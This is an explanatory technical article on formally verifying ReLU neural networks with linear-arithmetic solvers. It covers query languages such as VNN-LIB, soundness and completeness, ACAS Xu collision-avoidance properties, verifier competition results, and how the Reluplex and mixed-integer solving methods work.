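# Limits of formal verification for learned models: which properties linear-arithmetic solvers can and cannot certify

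## What a verifier is asked and what it can answer

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a stated requirement. Engineers have long applied it to hardware and hand-written programs, and later to neural networks. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces the first translation of a network into logical constraints to a 2010 paper by Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella. Training sets the numbers that determine a network's behaviour, so reading the program gives little idea of what it will do on an input nobody has tried. Verification can prove that a stated property holds for every input in a region, even when the region contains infinitely many inputs. The best-developed methods turn the network and the property into linear constraints, which compare weighted sums of variables with constants. A solver then decides whether any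 values of the variables satisfy all the constraints.

### A trained network as a function

A trained network is a fixed function from lists of numbers to lists of numbers. The inputs might be the brightness of each pixel in an image, or the speeds of two aircraft and the distance between them. Each unit in the network multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through an activation function. The activation function that matters most here is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Its graph has two straight pieces. A network built only from weighted sums and ReLUs is therefore piecewise linear, meaning that its inputs fall into finitely many regions, and within each region every output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

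A classifier computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Many classifiers also convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. Softmax doesn't change the order of the scores, so the raw scores are enough for questions about the predicted class.

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives two networks small enough to write out. Both have two inputs, three ReLU units and one output. The first is

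y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

and it computes exactly the larger of its two inputs. The last two terms always add up to x₂, and the first term adds the amount by which x₁ exceeds x₂, if it does. The second network has weights more like those that training leaves behind:

y = 0.24·ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂) + 0.84·ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂) + 0.97·ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂) + 0.07

It is harder to see what this model computes. Bollig lists its output at three points: 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). It seems to approximate the maximum of its two inputs, but three points do not show how large its errors can be or where they occur.

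### The question and its negation

A property, or specification, pairs a condition P on the input with a condition Q on the output. The verifier must determine whether the network's output satisfies Q for every input that satisfies P. In one of Albarghouthi's examples, a network advises aircraft how to avoid a collision and picks the action with the lowest score. P requires the other aircraft to be slow and at least 55,947 feet away, and one's own aircraft to be fast. Q requires the score for doing nothing to stay below 1,500.

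For Bollig's second network, let P be the condition that both inputs lie between 0 and 10, and let Q be the condition that the output is within 0.1 of the larger input. The points (3, 2) and (4, 9) satisfy both conditions.

The solvers that verifiers use determine whether any values satisfy a given set of constraints. To check that P implies Q for every input, a verifier therefore uses the solver to search for an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q. It gives the solver P, the description of the network, and the negation of Q. In the example, the negation of Q is that the output exceeds both inputs by more than 0.1 or falls more than 0.1 below at least one of them. Any input that satisfies all of these constraints is a counterexample. If none exists, the property holds everywhere in the region.

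One property, one network and one input region, put in this form, make up a query. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines the current version of the standard language for such queries. In that language, too, the verifier checks whether some input makes all the written conditions true together, so the person writing the query describes the failure rather than the desired behaviour. For a classifier that should answer "stop sign", the output condition is that some other class scores at least as high, written as one comparison for each other class, joined by "or". If someone writes the desired behaviour there by mistake, the file is still valid, but the verifier checks whether some input produces that behaviour, not whether every input does.

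The example query has a counterexample at (10, 0). The second unit's weighted sum is −1 there, so the unit outputs zero, and the network returns 10.853 where the larger input is 10. Now change P slightly, so that x₂ lies between 1 and 10. The second unit's sum is then at least −1 + 1.13 = 0.13, so this unit is always on, and so is the first. Only the third unit can switch, at the line where x₁ equals x₂, and that leaves two cases:

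- When x₁ ≤ x₂, the output minus the larger input is 0.07 − 0.0048x₁ − 0.0028x₂.
- When x₁ > x₂, it is 0.07 − 0.0057x₁ − 0.0019x₂.

Both expressions stay between −0.006 and 0.07 over the whole region, so no counterexample exists and the property is proved. Verifiers work similarly, splitting a query into cases and bounding each, on networks with far too many units to check by hand.

### What the verdicts mean

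A verifier reads the network and the query, runs a solver, and reports a verdict. "Sat" (satisfiable) means that a counterexample exists, so the property is false. The verifier returns the counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. "Unsat" (unsatisfiable) means that the region contains no counterexample, so the property is proved there but may not hold outside it. Running the network on a single input can't confirm an unsat verdict.

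"Unknown" means that the verifier's method finished without settling whether the property holds, and a timeout means that it ran out of time. Neither is evidence that the property holds. A long run without a counterexample is at best a test that the network passed. A timeout also depends on the time allowed. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that queries about the collision-avoidance networks originally took anything from seconds to days, and that some did not finish. The competition, which compares verifiers every year, allowed 116 seconds for each query.

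The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 queries. The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, 1,182 as sat and 1,982 as unsat. A correct verdict earns 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong verdict loses 150, so one error cancels fifteen correct verdicts. That penalty seems about right, since a verifier is useful only if people can rely on it.

The same results suggest that finding a counterexample is usually much easier than proving that none exists. One entrant, SuperSimple, is a deliberately minimal baseline. It first searches for a counterexample by following the network's gradient, then tries to bound the outputs without splitting into cases, and reports "unknown" if both fail. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner (1,007), but only 27% as many proofs (544). The 27% somewhat understates how much simple bounding can prove, because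 the proposers of several benchmarks had removed queries that it could handle.

### Proof and testing

Passing a thousand tests shows only that the property holds at those thousand points. In the two-input example, a thousand random tests might be enough to expose the fault, because the inputs that violate the property fill a thin wedge with nearly 4% of the square's area. Real networks have hundreds or thousands of inputs, and a fault can occupy such a tiny part of the region that random tests could easily miss it.

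In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) deliberately built such faults into 26 small networks with 10 to 75 inputs each. They trained the networks to give a wrong answer at chosen points and the right answer at every nearby point that an attack (a search for an input that changes the prediction) could find. They then ran a gradient-based attack with 1,000 random starts and 5,000 steps from each, followed by AutoAttack, which combines several attack methods. The attacks missed 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples. In the two networks where the researchers measured the distance, the planted points lay on average less than a thousandth of a unit from correctly classified inputs, while the regions extended 0.2 or 0.5 in each coordinate.

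The result shows that a network can pass testing far more thorough than a thousand random samples and still have a counterexample inside the region. It does not show how often this happens with ordinary networks, because these networks were trained to make counterexamples hard to find. If a correct verifier returns unsat, the region contains no counterexample.

### Sound and complete

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every query it accepts. An "unsat" result can be relied on only if the verifier is sound, but an incomplete verifier can still be useful if it reports "unknown" when it cannot settle a query.

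Incompleteness usually comes from a relaxation, a simpler set of constraints that allows everything the network can do and perhaps some things it cannot. For example, Bollig's first network computes the exact maximum of its two inputs, so when both are between 0 and 1, the output never exceeds 1. A verifier that bounds each unit separately finds that ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂) each lie between 0 and 1 and that ReLU(−x₂) is 0, so it bounds the output by 2. This bound is loose because the first two terms cannot both reach 1 at the same input. The verifier can therefore prove that the output stays below 2.5, but it must return "unknown" for 1.5, although that property is also true.

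The same trade-off appears with activation functions that have no linear pieces. Albarghouthi encloses the sigmoid in boxes. For an input between 0 and 1, the constraints allow any output from 0.5 to 0.73. If the boxed network has no counterexample, neither does the real one. If the verifier finds a counterexample, it has to run the real network on that input to check it, because the boxes may allow behaviour that the real network doesn't have. For ReLU networks the constraints can be exact, which is why complete verifiers exist for them.

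Some tools give up soundness instead. SobolBox, another entrant in 2026, samples the network to look for its highest and lowest outputs, and reports unsat if the range it finds contains no violation. Its developer calls these verdicts high-confidence but unsound. They may well be right most of the time, but they are test results reported with the same label as a proof.

A verifier's software can be unsound even if its method is sound in theory. Zhou and colleagues ran several established verifiers on their planted faults, and three of them (α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and a 2023 version of Marabou) reported proofs of properties known to be false.

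### Three ways to measure a small change

In many queries, P requires the input to be close to some chosen input, such as a photograph that the network classifies correctly. Three measures of distance are in common use. The ℓ∞ distance is the size of the largest change to any single input number. The ℓ₁ (Manhattan) distance is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. The ℓ₂ (Euclidean) distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

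The points (0.2, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9) differ by 0.3 in the first coordinate and 0.4 in the second. The largest change is therefore 0.4, the sum of the changes is 0.7, and the Euclidean distance is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. Under a limit of 0.5, the points count as close by the largest change and by Euclidean distance, but not by the sum.

The gap between the three distances widens with the number of inputs. A handwritten digit in MNIST, a standard set of test images, has 784 pixels, each a number from 0 to 1. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 gives a largest change of 0.1, a Euclidean distance of 2.8 and a sum of 78.4. Turning a single pixel from black to white gives 1 by all three measures. A guarantee "at distance 0.1" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which distance it means. The choice also affects the solver, because linear constraints can express the largest change and the sum exactly,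 but not the Euclidean distance, which involves squares.

### What to ask of a certificate

Someone who receives a certificate, meaning a claim that a verifier has proved a property of a network, can put three questions to it.

The property people want to verify can be hard to write down. An image classifier should label a dog as a dog, but Bollig points out that specifying which pictures show a dog is extremely hard, and that anyone who could do it would probably not need the network. People can instead specify a substitute such as robustness, which requires that small changes to a given picture leave the answer unchanged, but a network can meet that requirement and still misclassify the picture.

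A verifier can in principle decide whether a piecewise-linear network satisfies a linear property, though in practice it may run out of time first. For other kinds of networks and properties, an answer may not be guaranteed even in principle.

A test runs the actual software, whereas a proof concerns a mathematical description of it, which can differ from the software itself. Many solvers treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, while the deployed network computes with rounded ones. Roy and colleagues chose to allow this in VNN-LIB 2.0, where whoever writes a query can declare its variables "real" and thereby accepts that the verdict may be wrong for the deployed network.

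## Writing a property as linear constraints

A verifier can check a property only after someone has written it as a formula. For ReLU networks, the formula is normally in linear real arithmetic, a logic of weighted sums and comparisons. Bollig proves that this logic is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can determine whether any given formula is true for some values of its variables. Many useful properties can be written in this logic, including several that compare two inputs or two networks. A verifier may still be unable to check them, because the standard query language and the tools each leave out parts of the logic.

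### The grammar

Bollig's grammar has one line for terms and one for formulas, with a bar between the alternatives:

```
t ::= a·x  |  b  |  t + t
φ ::= t ≤ t  |  ¬φ  |  φ ∨ φ  |  ∃x. φ
```

Here x is a real variable, and a and b are fixed rational numbers. A term is a weighted sum plus a constant, such as 0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂ + 0.07. The simplest formulas compare two terms. Larger formulas build on these comparisons using "not" (¬), "or" (∨) and "there exists" (∃).

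The other usual symbols are shorthand. "φ and ψ", written φ ∧ ψ, stands for ¬(¬φ ∨ ¬ψ), and "φ implies ψ", written φ ⇒ ψ, stands for ¬φ ∨ ψ. "For all x, φ", written ∀x. φ, stands for ¬∃x. ¬φ. An equation is two comparisons, one in each direction. Even the maximum is available, since y = max(x₁, x₂) means the same as

(y = x₁ ∨ y = x₂) ∧ x₁ ≤ y ∧ x₂ ≤ y.

The logic does not allow products of two variables. In a·x, a must be a number, so the logic cannot express x₁·x₂ or x², which also rules out Euclidean distance and other curved properties. Some conditions that look like products or quotients are linear. For example, "the first score is at least twice the second" can be written as y₁ ≥ 2y₂.

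Which quantities are variables depends on the question. Training fixes the weights, so a weight times an input is a number times a variable, which linear arithmetic allows. But if the question is whether a property would still hold after the weights drifted a little, the weights are variables too, and linear arithmetic does not allow multiplying two variables.

### From network to formula

Bollig also proves that an algorithm can turn any ReLU network into such a formula, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. The network that computes the larger of its two inputs, y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂), becomes seven lines with "and" between them:

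```
z₁ = x₁ − x₂
(z₁ ≤ 0 ∧ h₁ = 0) ∨ (z₁ > 0 ∧ h₁ = z₁)
z₂ = x₂
(z₂ ≤ 0 ∧ h₂ = 0) ∨ (z₂ > 0 ∧ h₂ = z₂)
z₃ = −x₂
(z₃ ≤ 0 ∧ h₃ = 0) ∨ (z₃ > 0 ∧ h₃ = z₃)
y = h₁ + h₂ − h₃
```

Each z is the weighted sum entering a unit, and each h is the unit's output. A ReLU contributes one equation and one "or", whose two sides are the two straight pieces of its graph. For the input (3, 2), the only values that satisfy the lines are z₁ = 1, z₂ = 2, z₃ = −2, h₁ = 1, h₂ = 2, h₃ = 0 and y = 3.

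The full formula has "there exist z₁, h₁, …" in front of these lines. In a deeper network, the h's from one layer replace the x's in the constraints for the next. Convolutional layers, common in image classifiers, can be encoded the same way because they are weighted sums in which many weights are zero and others repeat.

Solvers differ in how they want to receive a ReLU. Some accept "or" directly. Others accept only linear inequalities plus variables that must be 0 or 1. For these, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, give an encoding that uses a switch and a very large constant M. With a single switch b, it amounts to

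h ≥ 0, −M(1 − b) ≤ z − h ≤ M(1 − b), h ≤ M·b, z ≤ M·b.

When b is 1, these constraints force h = z. When b is 0, they force h = 0 and z ≤ 0. M must be larger than any value the unit can reach. Otherwise the constraints exclude behavior the network can produce, and a proof based on them does not establish the property for the network.

### Properties that fit

In what follows, N(x) = y abbreviates the network's formula, and R(x) describes the input region.

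**Output range.** To require an output between −1 and 1, write

N(x) = y ∧ R(x) ⇒ −1 ≤ y ∧ y ≤ 1.

The solver searches for a failure, which is any output satisfying y < −1 ∨ y > 1. One benchmark in the 2026 verifier competition uses properties of this kind to check that networks replacing a database index output a position close to the right one.

The property "class 1 scores highest" is y₁ > y₂ ∧ y₁ > y₃, and so on for the other classes. Bollig lets a classifier resolve a tie in favour of the class with the lowest number, so with four classes it answers "class 3" exactly when y₃ > y₁ ∧ y₃ > y₂ ∧ y₃ ≥ y₄. Exact ties are rare, but a solver searching for any counterexample may well return one.

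**Largest change.** Let c be the chosen input. An input x lies within ε of c in every coordinate when

cᵢ − ε ≤ xᵢ ≤ cᵢ + ε for every i.

That takes two comparisons per input number, and the region is a box.

**Sum of changes.** Here the formula needs an extra variable zᵢ for each input number, to stand for the size of its change:

zᵢ ≥ xᵢ − cᵢ, zᵢ ≥ cᵢ − xᵢ, and z₁ + … + zₘ ≤ ε.

One of the two differences is the size of the change and the other is its negative, so zᵢ can't be smaller than that size. Without the extra variables, the constraint would need one inequality for every combination of increases and decreases, which is 4 for two inputs and 2⁷⁸⁴ for an MNIST digit.

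**Monotonicity.** Suppose that raising input k should never lower the output. The formula describes two runs of the same network, on x and x′:

N(x) = y ∧ N(x′) = y′ ∧ xₖ ≤ x′ₖ ∧ (xᵢ = x′ᵢ for every other i) ⇒ y ≤ y′.

Aerospace engineers at Collins use a local version of this for networks that predict a component's remaining working life, shifting the inputs by 5 to 20% from a given point. A property of two runs is easy to write as linear constraints, but it is usually harder to prove than a property of a single run.

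**Indifference to a protected attribute.** A lender may want a network's decision not to depend on gender. Bollig's formula again compares two runs:

The property requires the model N to give the same highest-scoring classes to any two inputs x and x′ that satisfy R and differ at most in gender: N(x) = y ∧ N(x′) = y′ ∧ R(x) ∧ R(x′) ∧ (xᵢ = x′ᵢ for every i except gender) ⇒ y and y′ have the same highest-scoring classes.

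If the data records gender as 0 or 1, the region can include the constraint x₃ = 0 ∨ x₃ = 1 to exclude values such as 0.4. The property rules out direct use of gender, but the network can still rely on salary or job title, which may carry much of the same information.

**Equivalence.** Someone who wants to replace a large network N₁ with a smaller N₂ can ask whether they always give the same answer:

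N₁(x) = y ∧ N₂(x) = y′ ∧ R(x) ⇒ y and y′ have the same highest-scoring classes.

To require that y and y′ have the same top-scoring classes, Bollig lists every set of classes that might tie for first place, which is 1,024 sets for ten classes. A shorter version requires, for each class i, that yᵢ is a maximum of y exactly when y′ᵢ is a maximum of y′. If the scores themselves must be close, the condition can be −ε ≤ yᵢ − y′ᵢ ≤ ε for every i.

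How a property is written can determine whether a solver can check it at all. Bollig's example is a network that predicts an election result from a list of people's ages. The order of the list should not affect the prediction. The direct formula has one copy of the network for every ordering, which for ten people means 3,628,800 copies. If the input region is symmetric, three copies are enough: one for the original order, one with the first two people swapped, and one with the first person moved to the end. If neither move ever changes the output, no reordering does, because repeating these two moves produces every ordering.

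### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about whether certified aircraft hardware had enough memory. A prototype replaced the table with 45 neural networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues wanted to prove properties of the networks, and used them as the main test of their solver, Reluplex.

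Each network has five inputs: the distance ρ to the other aircraft in feet, the angle θ to it, its heading ψ relative to one's own, and the speeds v_own and v_int of the two aircraft in feet per second. The choice of network depends on the previous advice (five possible values) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine possible values). The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (keep going), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the option with the lowest score becomes the advice. Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total.

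The ten properties express what the advice should be in particular situations. Property 3 covers an aircraft that is straight ahead and approaching:

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960.

The angles are in radians, so a ψ of about 3.14 means that the other aircraft is flying the opposite way. "Clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score here. A counterexample is an input in this region for which

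clear ≤ weak left ∧ clear ≤ weak right ∧ clear ≤ strong left ∧ clear ≤ strong right.

Property 8 applies when the previous advice was "weak left" and vertical separation will last for another 100 seconds:

0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60760, −3.141592 ≤ θ ≤ −0.75·3.141592, −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1, 600 ≤ v_own ≤ 1200, 600 ≤ v_int ≤ 1200.

(The grammar allows only rational constants, so π itself is not available.) The network should advise either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again. It fails if one of the other three turns scores below both:

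(weak right < clear ∧ weak right < weak left) ∨ (strong left < clear ∧ strong left < weak left) ∨ (strong right < clear ∧ strong right < weak left).

Katz and colleagues checked 171 combinations of a property and a network:

| | Situation and required advice | Networks | Result in 2017 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower aircraft: "clear" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timeouts | 109.6 |
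| 2 | Same situation: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23.0 |
| 3 | Straight ahead, approaching: not "clear" | 42 | all proved | 7.8 |
| 4 | Straight ahead, moving away but slower: not "clear" | 42 | all proved | 3.5 |
| 5 | Near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 |
| 6 | Sufficiently far away: "clear" | 1 | proved | 50.1 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | timeout | – |
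| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | refuted | 11.1 |
| 9 | Nearby aircraft after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 27.7 |
| 10 | Far-away aircraft: "clear" | 1 | proved | 5.5 |

The 166 queries that Reluplex settled took about ten days of computing in total. Running time depended heavily on the size of the region. In a separate test of robustness around single inputs, checking one input took 6 seconds when each coordinate could change by up to 0.01, and about four hours when it could change by up to 0.1.

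The counterexample to property 8 confirmed a disagreement between the network and the original table that simulations had also shown, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Property 2 failed for 35 of the 36 networks, but the fault lay in the property. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away, and this behaviour turned out to be acceptable. A solver's output doesn't show whether the network or the property is at fault, so someone who knows the system has to look at each counterexample.

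The same networks are now an easy benchmark for the best tools. Ladner and colleagues report that in the 2026 competition three verifiers, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, each settled all 186 queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query, proving 139 and refuting 47. There were more queries than in 2017 because the competition checks the first four properties on all 45 networks. Even SuperSimple, the baseline that never splits a query into cases, settled 92.

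This is a large improvement, though not all of it comes from better algorithms. All three tools ran on machines with a graphics processor, and developers have had years to tune their tools to this benchmark, the oldest in the field. The networks are also tiny by current standards, with about 13,000 parameters each. Each of the ten properties concerns a single piece of advice, so a network could satisfy them all and still lead two aircraft into a collision over a series of turns.

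### What the query language leaves out

Verifiers read properties from VNN-LIB files, which until 2026 were written in version 1.0 of the language. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) describes that version as a fragment of linear real arithmetic without quantifiers. A file could refer only to the inputs and outputs of a single network, so users could not directly write the formulas above for monotonicity, fairness or equivalence.

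Accounts of its arithmetic differ. Ladner and colleagues write that version 1.0 could not express general linear constraints. Roy and colleagues, who designed version 2.0, write that the two versions have the same arithmetic operations, but they also list nonlinear arithmetic among the new features. Version 1.0 never had a formal syntax and each tool accepted its own variant, which probably explains some of the confusion.

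People got around the limits by moving part of the property into the network. In one competition benchmark, the output of a network that steers a taxiing aircraft must stay within a margin of a linear formula in the inputs. Its proposers added a connection that copies the inputs to the output side, then a layer that computes the formula. For a power-grid benchmark, the proposers built sines and cosines into the network because VNN-LIB cannot express them. For properties that involve two networks, users merged both networks into one file.

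These tricks work, but Roy and colleagues object to the merging because the verifier no longer checks the file that someone will deploy, and because it can't reuse results about one copy of a network when analyzing the other.

Version 2.0, published in May 2026, removes most of these limits. A query can declare several networks, give a network several inputs and outputs, and constrain values in its hidden layers. The writer can also state that two declarations refer to the same network, or to networks with the same structure but different weights, so a verifier can reuse work across them.

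As an example, take Bollig's second small network, which stays within 0.1 of the larger input when x₁ is between 0 and 10 and x₂ between 1 and 10. The true maximum never falls when x₁ rises. Does the network share this property? Apart from a first line with the version number, the query is:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
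  (declare-input V real [2])
  (declare-output W real [1]))
(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.0) (<= V[0] 10.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] 1.0) (<= X[1] 10.0)))
(assert (<= X[0] V[0]))
(assert (== X[1] V[1]))
(assert (> Y[0] W[0]))
```

Numbering starts at 0, so X[0] is x₁. The first two assertions set the region, the next two let only x₁ rise, and the last describes the failure, a fall in the output. The solver returns sat. For (0, 5) the network returns 5.0560, and for (1, 5) it returns 5.0512. The drop is tiny, and whether it matters depends on the use, but the proof that the network stays within 0.1 of the maximum did not reveal it.

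Version 2.0 can also multiply two variables, which takes it beyond linear arithmetic. It still has only addition, subtraction and multiplication, so sines and cosines can appear only inside the network. Unlike the logic, the grammar that Roy and colleagues give has no free-standing variables, only the inputs, hidden values and outputs of declared networks. The sum-of-changes formula therefore cannot use z₁ to zₘ. One workaround is to declare a small extra network that computes the sum, using the fact that the absolute value of d is ReLU(d) + ReLU(−d), and then to limit its output.

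Writing such files by hand is tedious. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a robustness property for one image that takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB 1.0. They describe two higher-level languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, in which a user can write the property once and apply it to every image in a data set. CAISAR can translate the property into VNN-LIB for many verifiers, while Vehicle connects to fewer.

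### What the tools accept

A particular verifier may not be able to read a valid VNN-LIB 2.0 file. Version 2.0 lets a tool declare which features it supports, for example that it handles only one network per query. In the 2026 competition, every main-track benchmark came in both versions, and tools fell back to the 1.0 file when the 2.0 file contained something they didn't recognise.

Four benchmarks in the competition's extended track existed only in version 2.0, with 50 queries each. Two use the ACAS Xu networks, one for monotonicity and one for comparing networks of the same structure. The third uses nonlinear constraints, and the fourth has a network with several kinds of input. α,β-CROWN earned the maximum score in the extended track, so no other tool got more points on any of its benchmarks. PyRAT's developers extended it to properties with several networks and inputs. But SobolBox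 reads only version 1.0, and Agate, an early prototype, could not yet read the symbols for strict inequality.

So anyone who plans to verify a property of two networks should check whether the tool accepts both before writing the file. If it accepts only one, the older workaround of merging the networks is still available.

### "For all" and "there exists" together

Some properties need both quantifiers. "Every output is reachable" means that for every output y there is an input x that produces it:

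∀y. ∃x. N(x) = y.

In a more practical case, a lender might want every rejected applicant to have a way to be accepted. For every x that the network rejects, there should exist an x′ that it accepts and that differs from x only in savings, by no more than a set amount. Both properties can be written in linear real arithmetic, so an algorithm can decide them in principle.

Neither can be written in VNN-LIB 2.0, because its assertions contain no quantifiers and a query can only test whether a suitable input exists. Negation turns a plain "for all" property into such a query, but it doesn't help here. The negation of "every output is reachable" is that some output y differs from N(x) for every x, which still contains "for every".

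The mainstream verifiers don't seem to offer another way. None of the descriptions of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition mention such queries. A tool might support them through its own interface, but planning a verification project on that assumption would be risky.

Sometimes a person can remove the "there exists" by supplying the input. For Bollig's exact maximum network, the input (y, y) always produces y, so proving N(y, y) = y for all y is enough. This is an ordinary query if y has a bounded range or the verifier accepts an unbounded one. The lender could similarly propose a rule, such as "add 2,000 to savings", and use a verifier to check whether any rejected applicant would still fail after following it. If the verifier returns unsat, every rejected applicant has a way to succeed. If it finds a counterexample, the rule doesn't work for that applicant, but a different rule might.

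## How the solver decides a query and what it costs

A solver can take anywhere from a fraction of a second to an impractically long time to settle a query in linear arithmetic. The time depends largely on how many ReLUs are undecided, meaning on for some inputs in the region and off for others. Bollig's network for computing the larger of two inputs has exactly one undecided ReLU when both inputs lie between 0 and 1, which is enough to show how the main methods work.

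### One undecided ReLU

The network is y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂), and the property is that y ≤ 1 whenever x₁ and x₂ are between 0 and 1. The property is true because y equals the larger of x₁ and x₂. A solver proves it by showing that no input in this range gives y > 1.

Because x₂ is never negative, the second unit always outputs its input and the third always outputs zero, so y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂. The difference x₁ − x₂ ranges from −1 to 1, so the first unit can be either active or inactive.

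Bounding each unit separately, as in the earlier example, gives only y ≤ 2, which doesn't prove the property. Bounds computed this way are called interval bounds because they keep only the lowest and highest value of each quantity.

The triangle relaxation does better. Write z for x₁ − x₂ and h for ReLU(z). Between z = −1 and z = 1, the graph of the ReLU is flat from (−1, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (1, 1). The triangle with these three corners is the smallest convex region that contains the graph:

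h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ (z + 1)/2.

For a unit whose input lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the last side becomes h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). In the example, the relaxation gives

y = h + x₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + x₂ = (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2 ≤ 1.5.

This is enough to prove y ≤ 1.5, which interval bounds could not do. It cannot prove y ≤ 1, because at the input (1, 1) the triangle allows h to be 0.5, while the real unit outputs 0.

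The solver completes the proof by splitting on the sign of x₁ − x₂. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h = x₁ − x₂ and y = x₁. If x₁ ≤ x₂, then h = 0 and y = x₂. In both cases y is at most 1, so the solver returns unsat.

The proof works because, when x₁ ≥ x₂, the solver adds x₁ − x₂ and x₂ before looking for the maximum, so x₂ cancels. The split would not have helped with interval bounds alone, because they limit each expression separately to between 0 and 1 and so allow a total of up to 2.

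### Simplex with splits on demand

Once every ReLU is fixed as on or off, only linear constraints joined by "and" remain. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming, can decide whether such constraints have a solution. It starts from an assignment of values to the variables and repeatedly adjusts whichever variable is outside its allowed range. If a variable is out of range and no other variable in its equation can change to bring it back, the constraints have no solution.

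Running simplex once for every combination of on and off ReLUs would take 2ⁿ runs for n ReLUs. The Reluplex solver by Katz and colleagues instead postpones splitting ReLUs into on and off cases. It treats a unit's input z and output h as separate variables that may temporarily violate h = max(0, z), and tries to repair a violation the way simplex repairs a variable that is out of range.

Suppose the query is to find an input to the example network that gives y ≥ 0.5. All variables start at 0, so y is too small. The solver raises y to 0.5 and also raises h to 0.5 to keep y = h + x₂ true. Now h is 0.5 while z is 0, which violates h = ReLU(z). The solver raises z to 0.5, then raises x₁ to 0.5 to keep z = x₁ − x₂ true. Every constraint now holds, and the solver returns the input (0.5, 0) without splitting.

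The query for y > 1 can't end this way. Setting h to 1 and x₂ to 0.1 gives y = 1.1, but then z must be 1, which requires x₁ = 1.1. Bringing x₁ back into range violates another constraint. In the experiments of Katz and colleagues, Reluplex split on a ReLU after five such repairs. Here the split gives y = x₁ for z ≥ 0 and y = x₂ for z ≤ 0. In both cases y must exceed 1, but the only variable that could raise it is already at its limit, so simplex reports a contradiction.

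Reluplex is complete because each split fixes one ReLU as active or inactive for the rest of that branch. In a network with n ReLUs, all of them are fixed after at most n nested splits, and simplex can decide the linear problem that remains.

In practice the solver usually needs far fewer splits than in the worst case, because each split also tightens the bounds on other units, which often fixes them as active or inactive. On the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the 300 ReLUs often settled the rest. The solver can also undo several splits at once when it reaches a contradiction. For example, if it has made eight nested splits and finds that the fifth already caused the conflict, it can undo the last three.

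Even with these savings, proving property 1 (the limit on the "clear of conflict" score for a distant aircraft) on 41 networks took 1,522,384 splits, or about 37,000 per network. Trying every combination for a single network would have required checking 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Katz and colleagues also compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries, each with a limit of four hours. Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds. The commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three, Yices and MathSAT two each, and Z3 and CVC4 none. Gurobi solved its three quickly, without splitting, and timed out on the five where it had to split.

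### Switch variables

Gurobi solves mixed-integer programs, which are linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The previous section gave one way to write a ReLU in this form, with a switch b that must be 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, describe a variant that shows more clearly what the solver gains from good bounds. It writes the unit's input as the difference between its output h and a second nonnegative variable s:

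z = h − s, h ≥ 0, s ≥ 0, h ≤ M⁺(1 − b), s ≤ M⁻b.

When b is 0, s must be 0 and the unit is on. When b is 1, h must be 0 and the unit is off. M⁺ must be at least the highest value of z, and M⁻ must be at least the absolute value of its lowest value. A ReLU doesn't need b if the bounds on z already show that it is always on or always off.

A mixed-integer solver typically begins by letting b take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. In the example, both constants can be 1. Adding the last two constraints gives h + s ≤ 1, and replacing s with h − z gives h ≤ (z + 1)/2, the upper side of the triangle. This first linear program is therefore the triangle relaxation, with its bound of 1.5. The solver then solves the problem with b = 0 and b = 1 separately, the same split as before.

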